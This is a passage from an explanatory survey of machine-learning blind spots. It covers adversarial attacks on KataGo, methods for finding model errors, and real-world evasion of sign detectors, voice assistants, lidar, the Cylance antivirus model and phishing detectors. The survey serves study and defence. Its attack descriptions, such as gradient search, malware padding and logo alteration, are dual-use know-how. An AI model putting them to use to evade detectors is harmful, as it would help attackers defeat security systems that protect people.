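That is the newest network they tested. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks in May 2024, so these results don't show how its 2025 and 2026 networks would do. A newer network trained on the known attacks will probably resist them, but the results so far give little reason to expect it to resist a newly trained attacker.

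The second defence automated this contest. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

With a moderate amount of search, the final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But the attacker from the last round, which it had not trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, which is closer to a real attack. This attacker was trained with 5% of the compute and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

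The new attacker used another kind of ring. When the attacker threatened to cut the ring at a joint, KataGo made the usual connecting move, which filled one of the ring's last liberties and let the attacker capture the whole ring. Capturing one of the attacker's exposed stones would have saved the ring. To a person, this ring poses much the same problem as the earlier ones, so KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule.

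The training also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended original network won 66% of games against the final version, with 4,096 visits each. This trade-off came from the training method rather than from Go itself, since a perfect Go program would be both strong and robust.

The third defence used a vision transformer to test whether convolutional networks are to blame. A vision transformer can combine information from any parts of the board within a single layer, so information doesn't have to travel step by step around a ring. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play and estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

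The original attacker, trained only on KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The attacker's total training compute was 467% of the transformer's, a high figure because the transformer had received so little training. The extra training took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer, so this attack required a lot of compute relative to the others.

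The experiment rules out convolution as a necessary cause, though a much deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that expose its mistakes. They reached this view mainly by elimination and did not test a program trained without self-play.

### From Go to other systems

Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended settings. Go is easier in several ways, as it has few legal moves, an exact definition of winning and no noise. But it also gives the attacker some advantages. The opponent chooses half the moves in a game, while someone trying to fool a road-sign classifier may control one sign for a few seconds. The cyclic attacker also practised for about a million games, at no risk, against a program that never learned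 from its defeats.

The suspected cause may not carry over either. An explanation based on self-play wouldn't apply to most classifiers, which learn from labelled examples. The simpler explanation, that training contained too few rings, is a case of distribution shift and could apply to any learned system.

Other parts of the result seem more general. Go players, including many professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before. Years of expert use are therefore weak evidence about what a determined attacker could find. The same history is more reassuring for a system that nobody attacks, because KataGo loses hardly any games to a ring that hardly ever forms.

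A small input also gives less protection than it seems to. A Go board has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so testing can cover only a tiny share of them. The attacker made legal moves until the board reached a position that KataGo misjudged, without needing to corrupt the input as an adversarial example does. Checking that the input is valid can't stop this, and neither can a proof that small changes to a position leave the answer unchanged.

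The three defences failed much as many defences for image classifiers have, but the computing figures from the nine-round experiment give some reason for optimism. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. A developer who could find attacks with much less computing could train against many more of them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection might protect a Go program fully, though nobody has shown how large it would have to be.

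KataGo also has to move at every turn. It cannot abstain, and nobody checks its choice. Many systems outside games could be allowed to abstain and could have their choices checked. An amateur watching the board could have saved almost any of these rings, but would have had to notice the danger unaided, because KataGo still estimated that it was nearly certain to win.

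## How are blind spots found?

Wang and colleagues spent about 2,200 GPU-days training the attacker that exposed KataGo's trouble with rings. Most searches for blind spots are much cheaper. They differ mainly in what the searcher needs to start with:

| Method | What the searcher needs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | The model's weights and a labelled input | A small change to that input that causes an error |
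| Query-only search | The model's answers and a labelled input | The same |
| Subgroup discovery | A labelled test set and the model's predictions on it | Groups of similar cases with many errors |
| Human-led search | People who can judge the right answer | Confident errors, sometimes outside any test set |
| Consistency checks | A rule that right answers must obey | Answers that cannot all be right |
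| Failure search in simulation | A simulator containing the system | Chains of events that end in failure |

For small networks, a verifier can also return a counterexample or prove that there is none.

### Following the gradient

Gradient search looks for an adversarial example close to an input that the model gets right. It uses the loss $L$, a number that measures how far the model's answer is from the right label $y$. Training calculates how each weight affects the loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Gradient search keeps the weights fixed, calculates how each input number affects the loss, and changes the input to increase the loss.

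Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of the search as

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y))\big).$$

Each step moves every input number by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction increases the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any number that has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original value. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 8, $\alpha$ is 2, and a pixel starts at 100. If every step pushes it up, it goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and then stays at 108. The search recalculates the gradient $\nabla_x L$ at each step because the direction that increases the loss can change. This method is known as projected gradient descent, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

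The search's main limit is that it climbs to a nearby peak of the loss and may miss a higher one elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks were far apart but almost equally high. This suggests that one run usually comes close to the worst case, although they note that an isolated, much higher peak could still exist.

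Some defences leave a model's errors in place but distort the loss around ordinary inputs, so the gradient no longer points towards those errors. A search that follows the gradient then fails, and a fragile model looks robust. Researchers call this gradient masking.

### Searching with queries alone

Without the weights, a searcher can change one input number slightly, query the model again and see how its score changes. Repeating this for every number gives an estimate of the gradient. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) names ZOO as one of the best-known attacks of this type. The simplest form of the method needs one extra query per input number, which means five for the collision-avoidance network and 150,528 for a 224-by-224 colour image. A narrow input therefore makes a system easier for both testers and attackers to probe.

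*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. Its search changes the colour of a randomly placed square in the image, queries the model, and keeps the change only if it reduces the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label. The squares get smaller as the search continues. Gradient masking has no effect on this method, and in some tests it succeeded more often than attacks with access to the model's weights.

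The main burden of searching for blind spots is the number of queries required. On large photographs, *Square Attack* needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best similar method at the time. Newer methods need fewer queries because they use what a substitute model or an image generator has already learned, according to *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026). The search is harder if the system returns a label without scores.

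Both kinds of search find single altered inputs close to one the tester already has. Changing an X-ray by 8 brightness steps will not remove a chest drain from it, so neither search would have revealed that the pneumothorax network in Oakden-Rayner's study missed untreated patients.

### Grouping the errors

A radiologist found that blind spot by reading the network's mistakes and noticing what they had in common. Subgroup discovery, also called slice discovery, automates this. It takes a trained model and a labelled test set and returns groups of similar cases on which the model does badly.

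*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) finds blind spots in three steps. First, a separate model turns each test case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. This model learned from pairs of inputs and text, so it also places an image near a sentence that describes it. Next, a clustering algorithm groups cases that have similar embeddings, the same correct label and the same prediction. Using the label and prediction separates, for example, collapsed lungs that the tested model classified as healthy from all other X-rays of similar patients. Finally, Domino looks for the phrase whose embedding best matches each group.

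d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, use the embeddings in the tested model's own last hidden layer. Let $h_i$ be the embedding of case $i$ and $\ell_i$ the model's loss on it. The "spotlight" has a centre $\mu$ and a sharpness $\tau$, and gives each case the weight

$$k_i = \max\big(1-\tau\lVert h_i-\mu\rVert^2,\;0\big).$$

An optimiser moves the centre and adjusts the sharpness to make the weighted average loss as high as possible:

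$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\;\frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i k_i\ge S.$$

The minimum size $S$ stops the spotlight from shrinking onto the single worst case. d'Eon and colleagues set it to 2% of the test set for images and 5% for other data.

A model's worst individual errors often fall outside its blind spots. In a test on Amazon reviews, almost all the cases with the highest loss were reviews whose star rating contradicted the text, such as one that called a CD a waste of money but had four or five stars. The spotlight method was more useful. It found a group of Spanish reviews that the model, trained only on English, consistently classified as negative. Results on chest X-rays were less clear.

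### How many known blind spots do these tools find?

To measure what a tool for finding blind spots misses, researchers need to test it on models whose blind spots they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and EEG recordings. Their tool, Domino, identified 36% of the groups of inputs on which the models performed poorly, 12 percentage points more than earlier tools, and produced the exact name of the group in 35% of the tests.

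Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, had fuller control. They generated pictures of simple shapes and deliberately mislabelled certain combinations in the training data, so that each model learned one to three blind spots. A tool got credit for a blind spot if it returned groups that each lay at least 80% inside it and together covered at least 80% of it. They then repeated the experiment with real photographs and lowered both thresholds to 50%:

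| Tool | Share found, simple shapes | Share found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

The best tool, which Plumb and colleagues developed themselves, missed about half the blind spots in photographs even with the easier criterion. All four tools did worse when a model had more blind spots and, on photographs, when the blind spots were rarer. They often merged two blind spots into one group. The models had learned these blind spots from wrong labels, and naturally occurring ones may be easier or harder to find. Still, a tool's failure to find blind spots is weak evidence that a model has none.

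These tools can also raise false alarms. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is correct on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If a tool returned only the other 10%, the model would appear to fail on all such photographs.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested whether people draw such wrong conclusions. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 photographs and described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on. The researchers gathered photographs that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the model performed at least 20% worse on them. Of the descriptions based on Domino's groups, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's groups and 35% for groups of randomly chosen errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

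A description that fitted most of a group's photographs was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. For three-quarters of the groups the tools produced, the three students who saw the group did not all agree on what it showed. A group's description is therefore only a hypothesis until someone checks the model on other cases that match it.

### Letting a language model write the hypotheses

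Domino forms groups and then describes them, but some newer tools start with the descriptions. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list conditions that could confuse an object detector, such as "bicycle at night", and to suggest more from captions of the test images. A second model, which reads both images and text, scores how well each object fits each condition. The tool keeps a condition if the detector's error rate rises as the fit improves.

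In a test with weaknesses that experts had already identified, the tool proposed 102 conditions. Of these, 74% matched a known weakness, and together they covered 90% of the known weaknesses. HiBug2, an earlier tool that combines short tags such as "occluded", proposed 3,666 groups, of which 36% matched a known weakness, and covered 71% of the known weaknesses. Tags can't easily express relationships between objects, such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck", which was one of the detectors' real weaknesses.

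These figures probably overstate how well the new tool works. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that judged the matches, had also written the conditions. Zhang and colleagues had replaced all the detectors' other mistakes with correct answers, so the tools faced less noise than they would in practice. A repair experiment is more convincing. Retraining a detector with extra emphasis on bicycles partly hidden by people raised its average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining on bicycle photographs raised it only to 28.6.

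Most of the useful conditions came from the language model's general knowledge. Used alone, these conditions picked out the right cases with a precision of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for conditions drawn from the images and 0.73 for both together. So the method is likely to work best on difficulties that people have already written about. Before 2022, for example, a language model would have been unlikely to suggest rings of stones as a weakness of Go programs.

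The tool also can't confirm a suspected blind spot without enough examples. It suggested that cars severely hidden by trees might be one, but the test set contained too few of them to tell. *FailureAtlas* (2025) describes this dependence on a fixed test set as a general weakness of such methods. It generates new test cases instead, which is easier for the image generators it studies than for a medical classifier.

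Even when a description picks out the right group, it may be wrong about why the model fails. LADDER, described in *CASPER* (2026), retrieves sentences about attributes that seem to contribute to errors, then groups the images that lack those attributes. For the pneumothorax network, one such attribute would be a drain. But these sentences come from outside the tested model, and *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) warns that such explanations can be inaccurate. *CB-SLICE* uses networks that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then predict the label from those concepts, so an engineer can change one concept and see directly whether the answer changes. This requires a network built that way, and the explanation can include only concepts on the network's list.

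### Asking people to find errors

People can search for blind spots outside the test set. In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid online workers to find web pages that a classifier, such as one that screened for adult content, would get wrong. The reward grew with the size of the error, so confident mistakes earned the most. The workers found more errors than conventional testing did, and many more that the classifier made with confidence. These errors also tended to come from coherent areas that the model had missed completely.

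The workers could find only the errors they thought to look for, and someone had to confirm the right label for each page. The method also doesn't measure how often an error occurs in use, because the workers chose pages in order to cause errors.

In 2017, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues published a way to direct this effort. A model trained on photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats will confidently call a white dog a cat. To find such errors, their method groups unlabelled cases on which the model is confident by similar features, and a person labels a few from each group. When a group turns up errors, the person is given more cases from it, and occasionally some from the other groups. The method can find the error in this example only if the collection contains white dogs and the groups separate them from white cats.

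*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a person's answers to decide what to ask next. The person says whether particular cases belong to a suspected group of errors, and the algorithm uses the answers to define the group more precisely.

Combining people's corrections is difficult when a failure is rare. MIT's *Identifying Artificial Intelligence 'Blind Spots'* (2019), which describes work by Ramakrishnan and colleagues on this problem, gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot distinguish an ambulance from a large car. A person marks the system's decision to keep driving as acceptable when the vehicle alongside is a large car and unacceptable when it is an ambulance. If the vehicle is an ambulance in one case out of ten, a majority vote labels the situation safe.

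Their method uses the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which researchers developed to combine unreliable labels. It assumes that each situation is either safe or a blind spot, and estimates from all the data how often each type receives an "unacceptable" label. Suppose safe situations receive one 1% of the time, through human error, and blind spots 10% of the time. (These figures are invented.) One unacceptable label in ten is then more likely to come from a blind spot, by a factor of

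$$\frac{0.10\times 0.90^{9}}{0.01\times 0.99^{9}}\approx 4.2.$$

If a fifth of all situations are blind spots, the probability that this situation is one rises from 20% to about 51%. If two of twenty labels were "unacceptable", the probability would be about 82%, even though 90% of the labels would still be "acceptable". The output gives each situation's probability of being a blind spot, so the system can request help from a person wherever that probability is high.

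This method is one of the few that can find a sensor blind spot, because the person sees the ambulance even though the system's input doesn't distinguish it from a car. The evidence is limited because Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in video games with a simulated person, who gives cleaner feedback than a real one would.

### Checking answers against each other

Testers can find some errors without knowing the right answer by checking whether related answers are consistent. For example, no person can reliably say whether a chess program's estimate of a 62% chance of winning is correct in a complicated position. But if a position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, its mirror image must have the same value. A position with only one legal move must also have the same value before and after that move.

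Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used rules of this kind in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human player, sometimes gave clearly different evaluations to equivalent positions. At least one evaluation in each pair must be wrong, and showing this took no chess expertise.

A consistency check needs only the model, some inputs and a rule, so a developer could run one on every hour of driving video, for instance to look for cars that vanish for a few frames and then reappear. But an inconsistency doesn't reveal which answer is wrong, and a model can pass by making the same mistake every time. If KataGo misjudges a ring, it will probably misjudge the mirror image too. Wang and colleagues did expose the problem by comparing closed and broken rings, but they made this check only after learning from their attacker's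 games that rings mattered.

### Searching for failures in a simulator

Many failures develop over several seconds, so a single image or board position can't show them. Adaptive stress testing runs the complete system in a simulator and lets a search algorithm control everything that would normally be random, such as sensor noise or the movements of a pedestrian. The search looks for a sequence of events $a_1,\dots,a_T$ that ends in a failure and has the highest possible value of

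$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at time $t$. This sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. Without it, the search might return only freak events, such as a pedestrian sprinting into the side of a car.

Lee and colleagues applied the method in 2015 to a prototype from the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems, which includes ACAS Xu. In 2018, Koren and colleagues compared two search algorithms for finding collisions in a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which disturbances to choose, found collisions that were more probable than those found by a tree search, and it needed fewer simulator runs. Whether a real car would fail in the same way depends on how closely the simulator matches reality, and the search can't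 find a failure whose cause the simulator leaves out.

A search for the most probable failure may keep returning variations of the same one. Samvelyan's MADRID method, described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), looks for varied failures instead. Samvelyan used it to test TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells, groups starting positions by the cell the ball is in, and repeatedly makes small changes to them. For each cell, it keeps the positions in which TiZero does worst compared with other programs, because a position that every program would lose doesn't reveal a blind spot. One of the weaknesses it found involved the offside rule.

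### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%, because a system that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time. A rate just under that bound would still mean almost 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

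The tests also have to be independent. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but they all show the same road in the same weather. If developers fix the failures they find and run the same tests again, a clean result no longer supports the bound, because they have fitted the system to those tests.

The bound applies only to the mix of situations that the tests sampled. If 30 of the 3,000 tests took place in fog, the bound for fog alone is about 10%. An attacker can raise the failure rate by choosing the situation. KataGo could win 3,000 games in a row against ordinary opponents and still lose nearly every game to the cyclic attacker.

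Even an unlimited number of tests can miss a sensor's blind spot if the test labels come from the same sensor. For example, if two situations look identical on camera but need different answers, a person labeling the camera's images has to give both the same label. One of those labels is wrong, and a model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

In the fog example, 60 of the 1,040 featureless images hid an obstacle. People labelling the images would see no obstacle in any of the 1,040 and probably mark them all as clear. The model also classifies them as clear, so its test score would be 100% accuracy with no missed obstacles, even though it missed 60 of 200. Discarding the unreadable images before the test would produce the same perfect score.

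Gradient search, subgroup discovery and consistency checks don't help if they rely on the same images and labels. The 60 errors become visible only when the labels come from another source, such as a radar recording, a person at the roadside or a simulator that logs where it placed the car.

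## How are blind spots exploited in practice?

An attacker can make a one-channel system fail by changing the object it observes, changing the signal that reaches its sensor, adding harmless-looking content to a file or message, or behaving in a way the system's training data didn't include. Researchers have demonstrated all four methods. There is much less evidence that criminals use them, and most of it comes from phishing.

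### Changing the object

A sign detector computes its answer from every pixel of the sign, including pixels a person would dismiss as dirt or graffiti. Researchers have used this to design printed patches that make a detector miss a sign or report a different one. They usually find the pattern with a gradient search, and it has to work at different distances, angles and lighting conditions. Like the road-sign stickers mentioned earlier, these patches exploit a learned blind spot.

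Early papers from 2018, 2019 and 2022 described patches that hide signs, with success rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% against the models the patches were designed for. The average against other models was 51.6%. Commercial cars also seemed vulnerable. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, and reported that its signs consistently fooled a car in real driving conditions.

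Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) got very different results when they tested commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They rebuilt the three attacks and tried them on four recent models from best-selling US brands. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each patch using one of two public detectors and hoped it would also work on the car.

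They drove each of the 30 set-ups three times. Twenty-eight failed every time. The other two, both stop-sign tests on the same car, worked every time, so the overall success rate was 6.67%.

One likely reason is that most of these cars store the signs they recognize. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A patch that hides a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, because the car needs to recognize the sign only once to store it.

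Suppose the approach consists of $m$ moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability $x$, independently of the others. The chances of hiding a real sign and of making the car store a fake one are then

$$P(\text{hide}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1-(1-x)^m.$$

With $x = 0.5$ and five moments, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of this calculation to re-score the three hiding attacks on printed signs, this time against models the attacker knew completely:

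| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The 2022 attack's average success rate can mislead because its success varied with distance. The attack hid the sign in 88.9% of frames taken within five metres, but in only 3.1% of those taken from 15 to 20 metres away, where a car would almost certainly have recognised the sign and stored it.

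Memory makes fake signs more dangerous, because the car keeps a stored sign until it has passed it, whatever the camera records later. By the same kind of estimate, a fake-sign attack from the 2019 paper would succeed 64.2% of the time against models the attacker had not seen. The road tests covered only attacks that hide signs, so nobody knows whether the fake-sign attack would have worked on the four cars.

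Memory can't fully explain the low success rate, though. The one car that didn't remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, while the car that two attacks fooled did remember signs. The estimates also treat successive moments as independent, but a patch that works at one moment will probably work at the next, so the true success rates may be higher.

The test speed also favoured the cars. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 miles per hour, so the last 50 metres took about 22 seconds. At 30 miles per hour they would take less than four, giving a car far fewer chances to recognise the sign. Three failures in a row in any one set-up are compatible with a success rate as high as 63% there, although 84 failures across 28 set-ups make a high overall rate very unlikely.

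A printed pattern on clothing can hide its wearer from a person detector in the same way, but it is harder to get right because cloth folds as the wearer moves. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robots, vehicles and other systems that act in the physical world. Its table of attacks on machine vision includes a T-shirt from 2020 but gives no success rate for it. Of the 29 attacks in the table, 20 assume full access to the model and 15 alter a digital image rather than a physical object. Some of those classed as physical used only a driving simulator. A high success rate in this literature is therefore a poor guide to how well an attack would work on a street.

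### Changing the signal

Sensors respond to some kinds of energy that people can't perceive, and their output often doesn't show where that energy came from. An attacker who sends the right sound, light or radio waves can make a sensor record something that isn't there.

With voice assistants, the weakness is in the microphone. Its output is almost proportional to the incoming sound $s$, but strong sound also adds a small distortion that grows with $s^2$. If $s$ contains two tones, squaring it multiplies them together:

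$$2\cos(2\pi f_1 t)\cos(2\pi f_2 t) = \cos\big(2\pi (f_1-f_2)t\big) + \cos\big(2\pi (f_1+f_2)t\big).$$

Two tones can both be too high for people to hear while the difference between their frequencies, $f_1 - f_2$, falls in the range of speech. A microphone can then record a sound at that lower frequency that nobody in the room heard. Researchers at Zhejiang University demonstrated this in 2017 by giving voice assistants inaudible commands.

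Lidar, which maps its surroundings with laser pulses, has a similar weakness. It calculates the distance to an object as $d = ct/2$, where $t$ is the time a pulse takes to return and $c$ is the speed of light. A pulse from another source that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires looks like a reflection from an object 15 metres away. Radar also relies on returning waves, so false returns can make it detect objects that don't exist.

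Some attacks exploit blind spots in the sensor. A burst of ultrasound can produce nearly the same recording as a spoken command, and a false reflection can produce the same point in a lidar's map as a real one. Where the false signal leaves a trace, such as an odd spectrum in the recording, a model could learn to detect it.

In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving vehicles. They report that researchers have created phantom obstacles by spoofing lidar and radar, and that some newer attacks target several sensors at once. They also criticise the field for testing too little in the real world. Demonstrations in a simulator or on recorded data can leave out two problems an attacker faces on a road: aiming at a moving vehicle and matching the timing of its sensor.

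### Adding harmless-looking content

A malware classifier weighs signs that a file is dangerous against signs that it is safe. An attacker who can't remove the dangerous parts without breaking the program can still add safe-looking ones. Suppose a classifier blocks any file with a suspicion score above zero, a malicious program scores 4, and each harmless-looking piece of text lowers the score by 0.1. If the attacker adds 41 pieces of text, the score falls to −0.1 and the classifier allows the file, even though its malicious code is unchanged.

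In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber worked out which features the neural network in Cylance PROTECT, a commercial antivirus product, relied on. They found that adding certain text to a malicious file often made the network classify it as safe. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85% of the malicious files tested. Cylance's own tests found a rate of 50%. According to the note, an attacker would need little effort and no great skill.

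Cylance released a patch three days after learning of the problem. The company added checks for tampering, trained the model to detect when a few features dominated the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published method but thought the remaining features almost certainly made other attacks possible. It advised companies to add other layers of detection.

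A designer could completely prevent padding attacks by building a classifier whose suspicion score never falls when content is added to a file. But that classifier couldn't use any content as evidence that a file is safe, so it would probably block more legitimate software.

The same trick works on email. IRONSCALES, which sells email security, described a phishing message whose lure consisted only of images. The sender had pasted a genuine newsletter from an unrelated company below the images, after enough blank space that few readers would scroll down to it. A filter that reads only text would have found only the newsletter. IRONSCALES says two commercial filters let the message through, though it has an interest in showing that its competitors' products fail.

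Cylance's network missed the altered malware even though the malicious code was still in the file, so its blind spot was learned. This differs from the sensor blind spot of a text-only filter, which never receives the images.

### Behaving unlike the training data

The best-known example of fooling a detector through behaviour is an anecdote about US Marines, not a published experiment. Phil Root, a deputy office director at the US military research agency DARPA, told the story to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who included it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*.

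According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, engineers trained a person detector for six days on a squad of Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the sensor without being detected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

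If the story is accurate, it shows a learned blind spot caused by distribution shift. The detector had been trained on people walking, so it did not recognize a somersaulting Marine as a person. A guard watching the same pictures would have wondered about a box that crossed a field. The Marines needed only a rough idea of the training data to evade the detector, without any access to the model.

Six days of data from one squad is a very small training set, and most commercial detectors have been trained on far more varied data. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test didn't reflect what AI could do in 2023, but he argued that armed forces would still face the general problem because their opponents keep adapting.

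### How often does this happen?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics, and that this is why security staff haven't made defences against adversarial examples a priority. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. The database does include the Cylance bypass, but that was a demonstration by researchers.

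Other catalogues have the same problem. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some of them, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

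This sample could easily miss a sophisticated attack, since it contained only pages close to the detector's decision boundary. It would exclude any page that an attacker had optimised until the detector was confident that it was safe. Incident databases have a similar gap, because a victim may never learn that an attack succeeded or how it was made. The researchers acknowledge this in their slides, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

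*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it relies on Apruzzese for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. It does give plausible reasons why attackers might not use them: outsiders can't see the model's gradients, the detectors aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries, and the features of network traffic constrain each other, so an attacker can't change one freely.

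An attacker may be able to find adversarial examples using only queries, without computing gradients, so the absence of gradient attacks gives defenders limited reassurance. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one.

The best data on what real attackers do come from *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which tested several phishing detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023. Many of these detectors compare the logo on a page with a list of known logos and raise an alarm if, for example, the logo belongs to a bank but the web address doesn't.

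In a review of 1,000 missed pages for each of four logo-based detectors, simple visible differences accounted for 35% to 76% of the misses, depending on the detector. For example, some pages had no logo, while others had a logo in altered colours or a pop-up covering the page.

These figures overstate deliberate evasion. For one detector, outdated logos made up 19% of the misses, and a criminal who copied an old version of a bank's website may not have been trying to evade anything. The logos in the other misses looked much like the originals, and many scored modestly below the detector's threshold, which Ji and colleagues see as a possible sign that attackers had tuned them. This evidence is weak, because every missed page scores below the threshold, and the range they describe for one detector is wide, from 0.6 up to its threshold of 0.83.

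They also altered the logos on copies of well-known websites themselves, and paired the pages with misspelled web addresses. The table shows how many of these pages Phishpedia, one of the logo-based detectors, recognised as phishing:

| Change to the logo | Pages detected |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
| Small pixel changes from projected gradient descent | 58.3% |
| Different font | 34.7% |
| Different colours | 17.9% |
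| Logo removed | 11.4% |

Changing the colours harmed the detector far more than a standard gradient attack did. An attack designed for this detector might have done better, but a phisher has little reason to build one. However, simple changes can make the page less convincing to its victim. For example, a bank's login page without a logo may look suspicious.

### What a single channel changes for the attacker

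When a system has only one input channel, an attacker has to alter only that channel, and no other input contradicts the result. A voice assistant that has only a microphone can't check whether anyone in the room moved their lips. A camera system without a map can't detect that a stop sign is missing from a junction that has always had one. The newsletter trick works only because the filter doesn't compare the text with the images above it.

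A system with a single input channel gives attackers fewer entry points. Li and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition lock, which adversaries can attack only through what it perceives, so an attacker usually has to stand in front of it.

How much a restricted input channel protects a system depends on who can use the channel and how often. Anyone can send an email from anywhere and, if it fails, try again a minute later. An attacker who puts a patch on a road sign has to go there, risks being seen, and affects only that location. This difference probably explains much of why the evidence of real evasion comes from phishing, where an attempt costs almost nothing and a success can bring in money.

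Operators can make repeated attempts less useful for attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The system also delays its response, which makes it harder for a spammer to learn which change worked.

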